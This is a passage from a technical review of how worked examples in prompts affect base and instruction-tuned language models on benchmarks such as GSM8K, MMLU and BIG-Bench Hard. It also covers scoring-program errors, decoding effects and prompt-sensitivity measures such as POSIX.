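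The real distortion must be smaller than this, because problems differ in difficulty and 20 tries help little on a problem the model almost never solves. Responses with different first tokens can also make the same mistake. Still, the distortion favors the paper's conclusion, and the published scores don't show how large it is.

Even with fair sampling, 20 tries may be close to the point where large base models overtake post-trained ones. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) compares the two on benchmarks that include BFCL, a test of calling software functions. The post-trained models solve more tasks when the number of tries is small, but the largest base models overtake them at around 22 tries. The smallest base models never do. If GSM8K behaves similarly, whether a large base model beats its post-trained version could depend on whether the researcher allows 10 tries or 40.

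High starting scores also complicate the comparison. Four of the base models scored above 96% on GSM8K without exemplars, so none could have gained more than 3.5 points. Llama3-3B is the only pair in which the two versions started from similar and fairly low scores, 61.86% and 56.71%, and their gains were nearly equal, at 19.41 points for the tuned model and 17.21 for the base model.

One way to allow for the ceiling is to compare the share of failures that exemplars remove. For Llama3-70B, exemplars remove 80% of the tuned model's failures and 50% of the base model's. The corresponding figures are 65% and 50% for SmolLM-3B, and 51% and 40% for Llama3-3B. By this measure, some of the tuned models' larger gain from exemplars remains, though the problem of unequal tries affects these figures too.

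### The low zero-shot scores of tuned models

Unequal sampling can explain the base models' high scores, but not the tuned models' low ones. Without exemplars, the tuned Kimi-K2 solved 67.63% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K and 94.2% of the competition problems in MATH-500. The tuned Qwen3-0.6B scored 17 points higher than Kimi-K2 on GSM8K, with less than a thousandth of the parameters. The other seven tuned models all scored between 58% and 72%, with no sign that the larger ones did better. Since a model with 3 billion parameters and one with a trillion scored about the same on easy arithmetic, something other than reasoning ability probably lowered their scores.

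The required answer format is one possible explanation. Only the tuned models had to answer in JSON, while a helper model, Qwen3-0.6B, extracted the base models' answers. The tuned models' prompt also told them to "generate the required score", which suits a medical calculator better than a word problem. Eight solved examples would have shown them what kind of answer was expected.

If exemplars helped the five tuned models with 8 billion or more parameters only by showing them the accepted answer format, the scoring program would have to be missing between 27% and 36% of their correct zero-shot answers. That is a large share, but not an absurd one for a program that accepts only one format. Qwen3-0.6B doesn't fit this explanation well, because its scores with and without exemplars differ by only one point, and the smallest model should have the most trouble with JSON. Rescoring the saved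 responses with the helper model would show how much of the gain comes from format.

Munjal and colleagues had good reason to give the base models a helper, since strict scoring usually penalizes such models, but they did not give the tuned models the same help. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared a mathematical base model with models trained from it by reinforcement learning, using the same temperature and grader for both. Some of the improvement came from problems on which the base model had failed to finish with a boxed answer, although the correlation between such failures and the gain was weak, at 0.26.

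The near-greedy decoding may also have lowered the scores. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a similar shortfall with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained for long reasoning. It scored 38.5% on GSM8K with greedy decoding, while its published score is about 85%. They tested three prompt formats, including the one its developers recommend, on 100 questions, and the model scored between 38% and 44% with each. They ruled out the prompt as the cause and attribute the gap to greedy decoding, since the published scores come from sampling at a temperature of 0.6.

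Greedy decoding does not hurt every tuned model. In Jia and Mu's tests, the tuned version of Google's Gemma-2-9B answered 86.5% of 879 GSM8K questions correctly with one greedy response each. That is higher than any tuned model's zero-shot pass@20 in the table above. Cheng and colleagues also decoded greedily, but asked for a boxed answer instead of JSON, and found that strong tuned models did well on GSM8K without exemplars. The 30-point gains may therefore be specific to one prompt and one set of decoding choices.

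Munjal and colleagues posted their paper on 19 January 2026, and no revision or published reply appears to have followed. They acknowledge several of these limits, warning that other decoding settings and prompts could shift some of their findings and leaving the use of identical sampling for both kinds of model to future work. These limits matter less for their main purpose, because they did show that a base model with 20 varied attempts can compete with a tuned model on these benchmarks. But the claim about exemplars needs a comparison in which only the exemplars and the tuning differ.

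### Exemplar gains in other pairs

In other studies, the base model is the one that depends on exemplars. Jia and Mu tested the base version of Gemma-2-9B with and without three chain-of-thought exemplars, using 50 questions from each of three benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Benchmark | Base, zero-shot | Base, 3-shot | Exemplar gain | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
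| GSM8K | 50% | 76% | 26 | 86.5% |
| MMLU | 16% | 70% | 54 | 74.8% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8% | 36% | 28 | 57.9% |

Each base-model score is based on 50 questions and could easily be off by ten points, but gains this large are unlikely to be chance. Some of the gain must come from answering in the right format. MMLU offers four options, so guessing would score 25%, and a model that scores 16% is often failing to give a usable answer. The tuned model had less room to improve than the base model on two of the benchmarks, because it started at 86.5% on GSM8K and 74.8% on MMLU.

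Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, avoided the problem of secret tuning data by doing the tuning themselves. They trained 90 tuned versions of base models from the LLaMA-2 and Mistral families, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, mostly on rewritten language datasets of the kind Wei and colleagues used in 2021. Without exemplars, the base LLaMA-2 13B scored close to chance. With exemplars, its performance across tasks correlated significantly with that of its tuned versions, which were given none. They conclude that pretraining sets limits that a model does not exceed through tuning.

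This suggests that tuning can provide much of the benefit that exemplars give a base model, which is nearly the reverse of what the GSM8K table suggests. The correlation is weaker evidence for a shared limit, because some tasks are easier than others for almost any language model, so two unrelated models would also show a correlation. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also designed the comparison around tuned models without exemplars, so it provides little evidence of how much exemplars would have helped those models.

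The base models in Munjal and colleagues' study most likely did so well without exemplars because the decoding method made up for their absence. It tried 20 openings, and at least one of them was likely to lead to a solution. The base Gemma-2-9B produced only a single greedy response, so without an exemplar it had no further attempts if that response failed.

Base models also differ in how much they depend on exemplars. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes how hard it is to measure base models' reasoning in practice. On MATH-500, the quality and length of the exemplars could change scores substantially, and longer worked solutions generally helped. On harder problems, exemplars could hurt performance because the model kept its reasoning as short as the worked solutions it was shown. The developers therefore left out exemplars on those problems and took many samples. This worked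 well for the base versions of Qwen3.5-35B and Nemotron-3-Super, but GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did much worse without exemplars.

The effect on length could explain why the Qwen3 base models scored slightly lower on GSM8K when given eight exemplars. Standard GSM8K solutions are only a few lines long, and a model that would otherwise write more may write shorter answers to match. A paper that used longer exemplars might therefore report a different exemplar gain for the same base model.

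### Identical prompts without sampling

Some studies avoid the problems of decoding and answer extraction by comparing the model's probabilities for two possible answers. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) does this with 41 models, 21 of them tuned. Each of its 192 passages describes someone putting an object in one place and another person moving it, with or without the first person's knowledge. The passage ends with words such as "David thinks the wine is in the", and the model passes if it gives the higher probability to the place where David would expect to find the wine.

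Base and tuned models received the same text. The number of parameters was the only significant predictor of accuracy in a regression that also included instruction tuning and the amount of training data. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with an increase in accuracy of about 8 percentage points. However, average accuracy was 56.4% on a test where guessing scores 50%, so an effect of tuning would have been hard to detect. The models also had to answer without writing any steps.

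Trott and colleagues suspected that bare passages might put the tuned models at a disadvantage, so in a follow-up experiment they rephrased each one as a question and put it in the model's own chat template. Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models did not improve. This isolates the effect of prompt format on the tuned models, which is far smaller than the gains of around 30 points on GSM8K. Format could matter more when a model has to write out a solution, because an early mistake can ruin the rest of a long response.

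*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares base and tuned versions of models on their knowledge of population statistics, such as how common diabetes is in different age groups. Tuning made little difference overall, though some models improved and others got worse.

In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), the base and post-trained versions of each model completed plain text that began with the same six worked records. On simple mechanical rules, the post-trained version matched or beat the base model in nearly every case. On the larger set of criteria, its advantage was uneven, and at 32 billion parameters it did worse than the base model. Since every prompt contained exemplars, these results correspond to the 8-shot columns of the GSM8K table, where neither kind of model had a consistent lead.

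Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gave six base models and their post-trained versions identical prompts and found that whether post-training helped depended on the task. It made the models less accurate on average at judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, but it corrected several models whose base versions had done badly at judging negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". He excluded conditions in which a model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability below 30%. A similar check on the JSON responses would have shown whether the tuned models were failing at arithmetic or at the format.

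One of his experiments bears on the prior explanation. He told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI and measured how much their answers changed. Going from 20% to 80% should multiply an ideal reasoner's odds of "AI" by 16. The base models' odds changed by less than that, and most of the post-trained models' odds changed by more. A stated percentage is not an exemplar, but if post-training generally made models rely on their own associations at the expense of the prompt, the post-trained models' answers should have changed less than the base models' did.

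## Tuned models that gain nothing from exemplars

Munjal and colleagues' tuned models gained up to 33 points from exemplars on GSM8K. Cheng and colleagues found almost no gain on the same benchmark, even though some of their tuned models came from the same families. Their main models were from the Qwen2.5, LLaMA3, Gemma2 and Ministral series and had up to 72 billion parameters. The team ran these models on the full test sets of GSM8K and MATH and took one greedy response per problem.

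### How the scoring program lost correct answers

At first exemplars seemed to help on GSM8K, mostly because of the scoring fault described earlier. The prompts asked for the final answer in \boxed{}, a LaTeX command, but the scoring program, from the OpenCompass evaluation package, took the last number in the response as the answer.

Suppose a model solves the baker problem without exemplars and finishes with "The baker has \boxed{17} rolls, 2 more than the 15 she sold." The program takes the last number, 15, and marks the response wrong. If the prompt instead contains eight exemplars that all end like "So the answer is \boxed{13}.", the model tends to finish the same way. The last number is then 17, and the program marks the response right, although the reasoning is no better. In one real response that Cheng and colleagues reproduce, the model correctly boxed 6 but the program took 12.

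They changed the program to read the number in the box, and the zero-shot scores rose substantially, overtaking all the few-shot scores. That first comparison was uneven, though, because they still scored the few-shot responses with the old program, which may have missed some correct answers there too. In later experiments they used the corrected program for both, and in most cases exemplars left accuracy about the same or lowered it. The finding therefore holds up, but zero-shot's lead is probably smaller than it first appeared.

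Choosing the exemplars more carefully didn't change much. Cheng and colleagues tried seven methods, from random selection to choosing for variety or for solutions with many steps. A few combinations beat zero-shot on GSM8K by about 0.2 points, or fewer than three of its 1,319 problems. On MATH, where the models had more room to improve, nearly every method did worse than using no exemplars.

### Masked and scrambled exemplars

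To find out which part of an exemplar mattered, Cheng and colleagues replaced the questions with "xxx", then the solution steps as well, and finally the closing phrase "So the answer is". Accuracy fell at each stage and, with everything masked, returned to the uncorrected zero-shot level. They conclude that exemplars mainly show the model how to end its answer. But these scores came from the old program, so a drop could mean either worse reasoning or less regular endings, and it's unclear whether the solution steps contributed anything beyond format.

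In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues kept the exemplars' questions and damaged only the solutions. They replaced half of the tokens with "XXX", shuffled the words into nonsense, or replaced every word. Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters usually did about as well as with intact solutions, and the largest sometimes did slightly better with half the tokens replaced. The researchers take this as evidence that strong models largely ignore exemplars and rely on the instruction. However, their prompts included the instruction to reason step by step with every question, which made it easy for the models to do so.

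Another of their results suggests that the models don't completely ignore exemplars. They replaced the traditional solutions with ones written by two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1, and accuracy was generally higher than with the eight traditional exemplars. In at least one case, Qwen2.5-72B on MATH with six solutions by Qwen2.5-Max, it was also higher than with no exemplars. If the models took nothing from the exemplars, changing who wrote them shouldn't affect accuracy. The DeepSeek-R1 solutions were so long that each prompt contained at most four, and the smaller number could explain some of the advantage of these prompts over the traditional ones.

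Cheng and colleagues also plotted attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. In Qwen2.5-7B, the weights on the exemplars were low. This is weak evidence, because the plot shows only one of the model's hundreds of attention heads, in the last layer, on one test problem.

### Tuned models that still gain

The weaker models that still gained from exemplars after the correction, LLaMA2-7B, Qwen-7B and LLaMA3.2-1B, are all instruction-tuned. So are LLaMA3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which did best without exemplars. Instruction tuning alone therefore isn't enough to make a model indifferent to exemplars. Size doesn't fully explain the difference either, since Qwen2.5-1.5B is much smaller than LLaMA2-7B. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is exposure to written-out solutions, which could have occurred in pretraining or post-training.

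Their design can't separate those two stages, because the main experiments include no base models. They excluded base models because the smaller ones often repeated themselves or went on to write further questions. An appendix reports results for one base model, Qwen2.5-72B, but the scoring fault distorted those too. If base models of the same generation were just as indifferent to exemplars, the cause would lie in pretraining. Munjal and colleagues' Qwen3 base models scored slightly lower with exemplars, which suggests this may be so, though the decoding method complicates the comparison.

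### The same responses scored in two ways

Both the scoring explanation and the likelihood explanation fit Cheng and colleagues' results, because correcting the scoring program removed the gain from exemplars and every prompt already asked for steps. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a prompt that doesn't ask for steps and a scoring method that can handle answers in any format.

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide both in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*. They tested three tuned models on GSM8K: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mathstral-7B, which Mistral tuned for mathematics. The exemplars were random problems from GSM8K's training set, whose solutions end with four hash signs and the answer. The researchers extracted the answer from each response twice, once with a simple rule that searched for the hash signs and once with a follow-up prompt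 telling the model to state its final answer as a single number. They averaged the results over ten runs with different random seeds.

| Model | 1 exemplar, rule | 1 exemplar, follow-up prompt | 16 exemplars, rule | 16 exemplars, follow-up prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 60.8% | 72.2% | 72.2% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% | 86.9% | 81.1% | 84.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 78.0% | 78.8% | 79.3% |

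After one exemplar, Qwen2.5-7B almost never used the hash signs, so the rule missed nearly all of its correct answers. Under the rule, accuracy appeared to rise by 78 points between one exemplar and 16, but it fell by 2.4 points when measured with the follow-up prompt. The scoring explanation accounts for almost all of this apparent gain. The fault also isn't unique to OpenCompass, since a different program with a different answer format produced an even larger error here.

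The likelihood explanation becomes relevant when the exemplars are removed. Pushkin and colleagues gave the models the question alone, and in a separate condition started the response with "Let's think step by step". The next table compares these scores with those for eight exemplars from GSM8K, using the follow-up prompt. The last two columns are for exemplars the models wrote themselves.

| Model | Question alone | Response starts "Let's think step by step" | 8 GSM8K solutions | 8 of the model's own solutions | 8 of its own "step by step" solutions |
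|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 73.0% | 83.3% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 86.4% | 89.4% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 79.8% | 75.8% | 82.0% |

The GSM8K exemplars raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 12.5 points over the question alone. Difficulty extracting the model's answers is unlikely to explain the gap, because the follow-up prompt nearly always produced a usable number. One response reproduced in the paper suggests that the problem was giving an answer before doing the calculation. Asked how much water was in a mixture of drinks, the model began with "16 liters", calculated the correct answer of 15, and then continued until it got back to 16.

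Prefilling the opening words of the response tests the likelihood explanation, and the result fits it. With the "step by step" opening and no exemplars, Llama-3.1-8B scored 81.4%, slightly more than with the eight GSM8K solutions. Mathstral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B gained only 2.3 points from the opening, presumably because they were already writing out their steps.

This also explains why exemplars helped Llama-3.1-8B here but made little difference to it in Cheng and colleagues' tests, where the prompt always asked for steps. Scoring seems to account for most of the apparent gain when the prompt already asks for steps and the scoring program expects one format, while likelihood seems to account for the remaining gain when the prompt is a bare question and the model sometimes answers too soon. Neither result shows that tuning produced the behaviour, because Pushkin and colleagues didn't test base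 models either.

### Exemplars that lower accuracy

Neither explanation accounts for Mathstral-7B, which lost almost 11 points when given GSM8K's solutions. It was already reasoning without them, and the follow-up prompt could extract its answers. Pushkin and colleagues attribute the loss to distraction, arguing that a model does worse at the problem when it has to imitate someone else's style and format.

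Results with exemplars that the models wrote themselves support this. The researchers had each model solve the training problems and used its solutions with correct answers as exemplars. With eight of its own solutions, Mathstral-7B scored 83.3%, about the same as with no exemplars and 10 points higher than with GSM8K's exemplars. For this model, exemplar gain is near zero or negative, while exemplar influence is large. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that strong models ignore exemplars, at least when the prompt doesn't also tell them to reason step by step.

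Llama-3.1-8B reproduced the weaknesses of its own solutions when they were used as exemplars. Its accuracy was 72.8% with sixteen solutions it had written freely and 84.4% with sixteen it had written after the "step by step" opening. Cutting off text that ran on after the answer and dropping solutions with missing steps raised the lower figure by only 2.2 points.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B also suggest that conforming to a given format lowers accuracy. With one GSM8K exemplar, the model kept to its own format almost every time and scored 86.9%. When the researchers added an instruction to use GSM8K's format, it did so and scored 83.4%. But the same instruction slightly raised the other two models' scores with one exemplar, so the drop may be specific to Qwen.

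Shorter reasoning is another possible cause, as with the base models that AliceAI's developers tested. Cheng and colleagues suspected something similar in Ministral-8B, which seemed to copy the exemplars' simplified reasoning.

In Pushkin and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5-7B scored 87.6% with four exemplars and the follow-up prompt, only one point below its score with the question alone. They therefore overstate the harm when they report that it never exceeded 83.4% with GSM8K exemplars. The case against exemplars is much stronger for Mathstral-7B. Mistral published a score of 77.1% for that model, measured with exemplars, and the model scores higher with the question alone. Developers also used few-shot prompts to evaluate Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-Math, so some published scores may understate what the models can do.

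### Models that write out their steps unasked

Researchers noticed this kind of insensitivity soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the question alone, the question followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", or the question followed by "Let's think step by step".

| Task | Question alone | Answer phrase | "Let's think step by step" |
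|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.8% | 44.0% | 74.4% |
| MultiArith | 91.8% | 79.0% | 96.0% |
| Joining the last letters of words | 2.6% | 1.0% | 70.4% |
| Tracking objects that people swap | 27.7% | 30.7% | 58.9% |

On GSM8K, asking for steps made almost no difference, because ChatGPT wrote them anyway. Accuracy fell by almost 32 points with the answer phrase, which was a cue to skip them. On the letter and swap tasks, ChatGPT tended to answer at once unless the prompt asked for steps. Its answers to the bare swap questions were no better than chance, which is about 33% with three people and three objects. In the accuracy formula, r was high for arithmetic and low for letters and swaps, even though the model was the same.

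Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on arithmetic problems together with instructions to reason, so that the model followed the instruction even when the prompt omitted it. They had no access to the training data and inferred this from the pattern of scores. That pattern is consistent with their explanation, but also with training on worked arithmetic solutions that included no such instruction.

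*How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT, given only the word "Calculate:" and an expression, wrote out steps for long expressions and answered easy ones directly. Asking for steps lowered its overall accuracy from 74% to 66%. A model that already writes out steps only when a problem needs them has little to gain from a prompt that always asks for them.

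*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) describes ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 as using chain of thought by default on reasoning problems. Llama-3.1-8B still gained 14 points from the "step by step" opening, so this default can often fail, at least in a small model.

### Reasoning models

For models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, the advice is now to leave exemplars out because they do harm, not merely because they don't help. Cheng and colleagues cite DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 as evidence that few-shot prompts can lower the model's performance. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) likewise recommends zero-shot or structured prompts for R1, especially on complex tasks.

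The training of R1's predecessor, R1-Zero, suggests a reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that every training prompt described a conversation in which the assistant thinks before it answers, then gave a single question with no exemplars. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between special tags, over 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. After that, the model should almost always begin by reasoning, so under the likelihood explanation exemplars have nothing to add. The format-match explanation better accounts for any harm, because a prompt full of solved problems is unlike any prompt in that training. R1 itself went through several further stages, including supervised tuning, so this argument applies to it only if those stages also used mostly single questions.

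These findings may not carry over to the reasoning models of late 2026. Pushkin and colleagues published their results in August 2026, but the three models they tested date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model like R1.

Even R1 benefits from exemplars on some tasks. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1's accuracy in sorting Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment rose from 76.77% without exemplars to 91.29% with 30. The exemplars may have helped because they show where the line falls between four stars and five, which a review alone doesn't. A GSM8K problem, by contrast, contains everything needed to solve it.

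## How much answers vary when the prompt is altered

Even if exemplars don't improve a model's performance, its answers can change when someone rewords the question (prompt variance) or alters the exemplars (exemplar influence). These changes don't show up in exemplar gain when they cancel out over a benchmark.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of few-shot prompts, such as the separators and spacing. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between the best and worst formats, and the sensitivity persisted with larger models, more exemplars and instruction tuning. Because this gap measures only accuracy, it misses cases where a new format changes one wrong answer to another.

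### The POSIX index

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed an index that takes no account of whether answers are correct. Take N versions of a prompt, x₁ to x_N, and let the model respond to each, giving y₁ to y_N. Then see how much the probability of each response changes when another version replaces the prompt that produced it:

ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) · |log( p(yⱼ | xᵢ) / p(yⱼ | xⱼ) )|

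Lⱼ is the number of tokens in yⱼ, and dividing by it makes long and short responses comparable. POSIX is the average of ψ over all the prompts in a dataset. It is zero if rewording never changes the probability of a response.

Here is an invented example with two wordings of a multiple-choice question:

| Prompt | Probability of "A" | Probability of "B" |
|---|---|---|
| First wording | 0.8 | 0.1 |
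| Second wording | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The model answers A to the first wording and B to the second. Swapping the prompts halves the probability of A and divides the probability of B by five. The natural logarithms of 2 and 5 are 0.69 and 1.61, and their average is ψ = 1.15.

The index also depends on how confident the model is. Suppose one model gives A 60% and B 40% under the first wording, and the reverse under the second. Its ψ is 0.41. A second model that goes from 95% and 5% to the reverse has a ψ of 2.94, about seven times as high, although both models switch from A to B. If tuning makes a model more confident, POSIX can rise even though the model's answers change no more often.

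### Base and tuned models on POSIX

Chatterjee and colleagues compared four base models with their released tuned versions. The prompts were MMLU questions and 5,000 open-ended requests from the Alpaca dataset, all without exemplars. They made 60 variants of each prompt: 20 with spelling errors, 20 with a different template (the labels and punctuation around the question) and 20 paraphrased by GPT-3.5. Each cell in the table below gives the index for the base model, then for the tuned one.

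| Pair | MMLU, spelling | MMLU, template | MMLU, paraphrase | Alpaca, spelling | Alpaca, template | Alpaca, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.08 → 0.08 | 1.12 → 0.81 | 0.16 → 0.14 | 0.15 → 0.25 | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.25 → 0.66 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.09 → 0.09 | 1.11 → 1.05 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.12 → 0.18 | 0.15 → 0.15 | 0.25 → 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.07 → 0.11 | 1.22 → 1.46 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.18 → 0.20 | 0.22 → 0.12 | 0.24 → 0.30 |
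| OLMo 7B | 0.20 → 0.53 | 1.67 → 1.50 | 0.19 → 0.83 | 0.36 → 0.65 | 0.37 → 0.19 | 0.28 → 0.63 |

The tuned models were less sensitive to template changes in three of the four pairs on MMLU and three on Alpaca. On Alpaca, they were more sensitive to spelling errors and paraphrases in every pair. These two changes made little difference on MMLU, except for OLMo.

Some of the rise on open-ended requests may come from better instruction following. One Alpaca prompt is "How much do you know about Buddhism?", and its paraphrases include "Are you familiar with the principles of Buddhism?" and "Can you share your knowledge of Buddhism with me?" An assistant could reasonably answer one with a yes and another with an account of Buddhism. A base model that continued all three in much the same way would get a lower index.

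The template result doesn't extend to harder problems. Chatterjee and colleagues also changed the templates of 2,700 BIG-Bench Hard problems, the part of their study closest to reasoning, and added a fifth pair, Llama-2 13B. The tuned version was more sensitive in four of the five pairs, and all five differences were the reverse of those on MMLU. Mistral was the exception on both benchmarks. On BIG-Bench Hard, its tuned version had an index of 0.54, against 0.97 for its base.

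### Tuning on FLAN alone

The released models had been through both instruction tuning and preference training. To separate their effects, Chatterjee and colleagues tuned two of the base models without preference training, using FLAN, the collection of rewritten datasets from Wei and colleagues' 2021 study.

| Model | MMLU, template | Alpaca, spelling | Alpaca, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, base | 1.12 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
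| Llama-2 7B, FLAN only | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2 7B, released chat version | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 1.22 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Mistral 7B, FLAN only | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B, released tuned version | 1.46 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

FLAN tuning cut sensitivity to MMLU templates by 80% in Llama-2 and 45% in Mistral. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest this is because FLAN contains many multiple-choice questions in many templates, which fits the format-match explanation. That explanation would also account for why tuned models did no better with new templates on BIG-Bench Hard, if they had seen fewer problems of that kind.

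FLAN tuning barely changed sensitivity to paraphrases, while the released Llama-2 chat model was far more sensitive to them. Preference training could be the cause, but so could the different instruction data Meta used. Supervised tuning alone can also raise sensitivity. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) tuned five base models on each of three datasets and often found that they became more sensitive. Llama-3-8B did so with all three datasets. Giving less weight to the response tokens in the training objective consistently lowered sensitivity, so the data are not the only cause.

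Including examples in a prompt makes models less sensitive to changes in the prompt, and the effect seems to be larger for base models. One example lowered the base Mistral model's sensitivity index for MMLU template changes from 1.22 to 0.20, but lowered the tuned version's only from 1.46 to 1.39. Across Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B and the three kinds of prompt change, one example reduced sensitivity by a larger proportion in the base model than in the tuned model in five of six comparisons. Second and third examples usually reduced it little further.

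*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) also reports that exemplars reduce sensitivity, using a different measure. It found almost all tuned models less sensitive than their base versions on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The POSIX results for multiple-choice templates mostly show the same pattern, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

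### Variation that comes from scoring

Part of the measured variation is a scoring error. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven tuned models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. The usual way to score ARC is to compare the probabilities of the answer options, without letting the model write an answer. With this method, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote an answer and a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether it was correct, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

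The scoring method made much less difference on MATH, where the ordinary scoring program already recognized equivalent expressions. Accuracy varied little across prompts with either method, so tuned models seem fairly stable on mathematics when the scoring is good.

However, overall accuracy can stay stable even when the answers to individual questions change. Hua and colleagues had people check 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. GPT-4.1-mini was either right every time or wrong every time on 68% of the MATH questions. On the other 32%, whether it was right depended on the template. Hua and colleagues count this as evidence of stability, but the variation might matter to someone who needs the answer to one particular problem.

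*JudgeSense* (2026) also raises the objection that using a model as the judge could just move the sensitivity from one model to the other. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rephrasing the judge's own prompt reduced agreement between verdicts from 0.89 to 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This is less of a problem for Hua and colleagues than it looks, because they kept the judge's prompt fixed within each benchmark, and a different judge model gave almost the same results on ARC. Also, the two tasks on which *Prompt Lottery* found acceptable agreement appear to concern whether short factual answers are correct, which is close to what Hua and colleagues' judge had to assess.

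In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) further trained tuned Qwen3 models on single tasks and measured the standard deviation of their scores across ten paraphrased instructions. When the task was to rank search results, the extra training reduced this standard deviation by 67–71% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 54–57% in the 4-billion one. It had no reliable effect on the 8-billion one, whose scores varied little to begin with.

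On a second task, judging whether products matched a shopper's search, the direction of the change depended on the scoring method. When the 8-billion-parameter model wrote its answer, the standard deviation rose from 1.2 points to 1.4 or 1.7, depending on the instruction used in training. When Choi instead used the label with the higher probability as the model's answer, the standard deviation fell from 1.4 to 1.2 or stayed at 1.4. Formatting failures can't explain the difference, because the model wrote a valid label more than 99.8% of the time. The changes are small, but many of the differences between base and tuned models in this literature are also small.

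Hua and colleagues tested no base models, so their results don't show whether tuning reduces the variation that remains after good scoring. POSIX includes base models and needs no answer matching, but its creators acknowledge that it can count two phrasings of the same answer as a difference.

### Exemplars that contradict the model's associations

The influence of worked examples is a separate matter, and experiments with altered labels are still the clearest test of how tuning affects it. Jerry Wei and colleagues used seven classification tasks, including sentiment analysis and the detection of hate speech and duplicate questions. Reversed labels lowered PaLM's accuracy to as low as 31% but misled the tuned Flan-PaLM much less. Flan-PaLM also did better than PaLM with meaningless labels such as "foo".

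With the meaningless labels, Flan-PaLM-8B nearly matched PaLM-62B. Only the exemplars show what "foo" means, so tuning should have hurt performance here if it made models ignore exemplars in general. The results therefore support the prior explanation.

Tuning doesn't always prevent a model from following reversed labels, though. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which is also tuned, fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with reversed ones, so it followed the reversed labels more closely than any PaLM base model did. Jerry Wei and colleagues didn't compare it with GPT-3 because they didn't know whether the two shared a base model. Flan-PaLM may resist reversed labels because its tuning data used labels with their ordinary meanings, sometimes in prompts with exemplars, which would have taught it to expect those meanings.

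This may not carry over to multi-step reasoning. Labels are conventions that exemplars can redefine, but an exemplar containing "18 − 5 = 12" is more likely to be a mistake than a new rule for subtraction, and a model that writes out its own steps can calculate the answer itself. Bad steps could still do harm if the model copies their style or method, but a stronger prior about the meaning of labels wouldn't necessarily protect against that.

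*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) comes closer to testing reasoning by using Navigate, a BIG-Bench Hard task that asks whether a series of moves leads back to the starting point. When "yes" and "no" were swapped, prompting with exemplars alone worked very badly, while fine-tuning did much better. Even on this task, a model could follow every move correctly and still answer wrongly because it failed to swap the final word.

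### Exemplars that carry new information

Whether tuning weakens the influence of examples in the prompt may depend on what the examples are for. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) distinguish examples that draw out an existing ability from examples that supply information the model couldn't otherwise have, such as one person's answers to several survey questions when the task is to predict that person's next answer. They compared base and tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B on both kinds of task.

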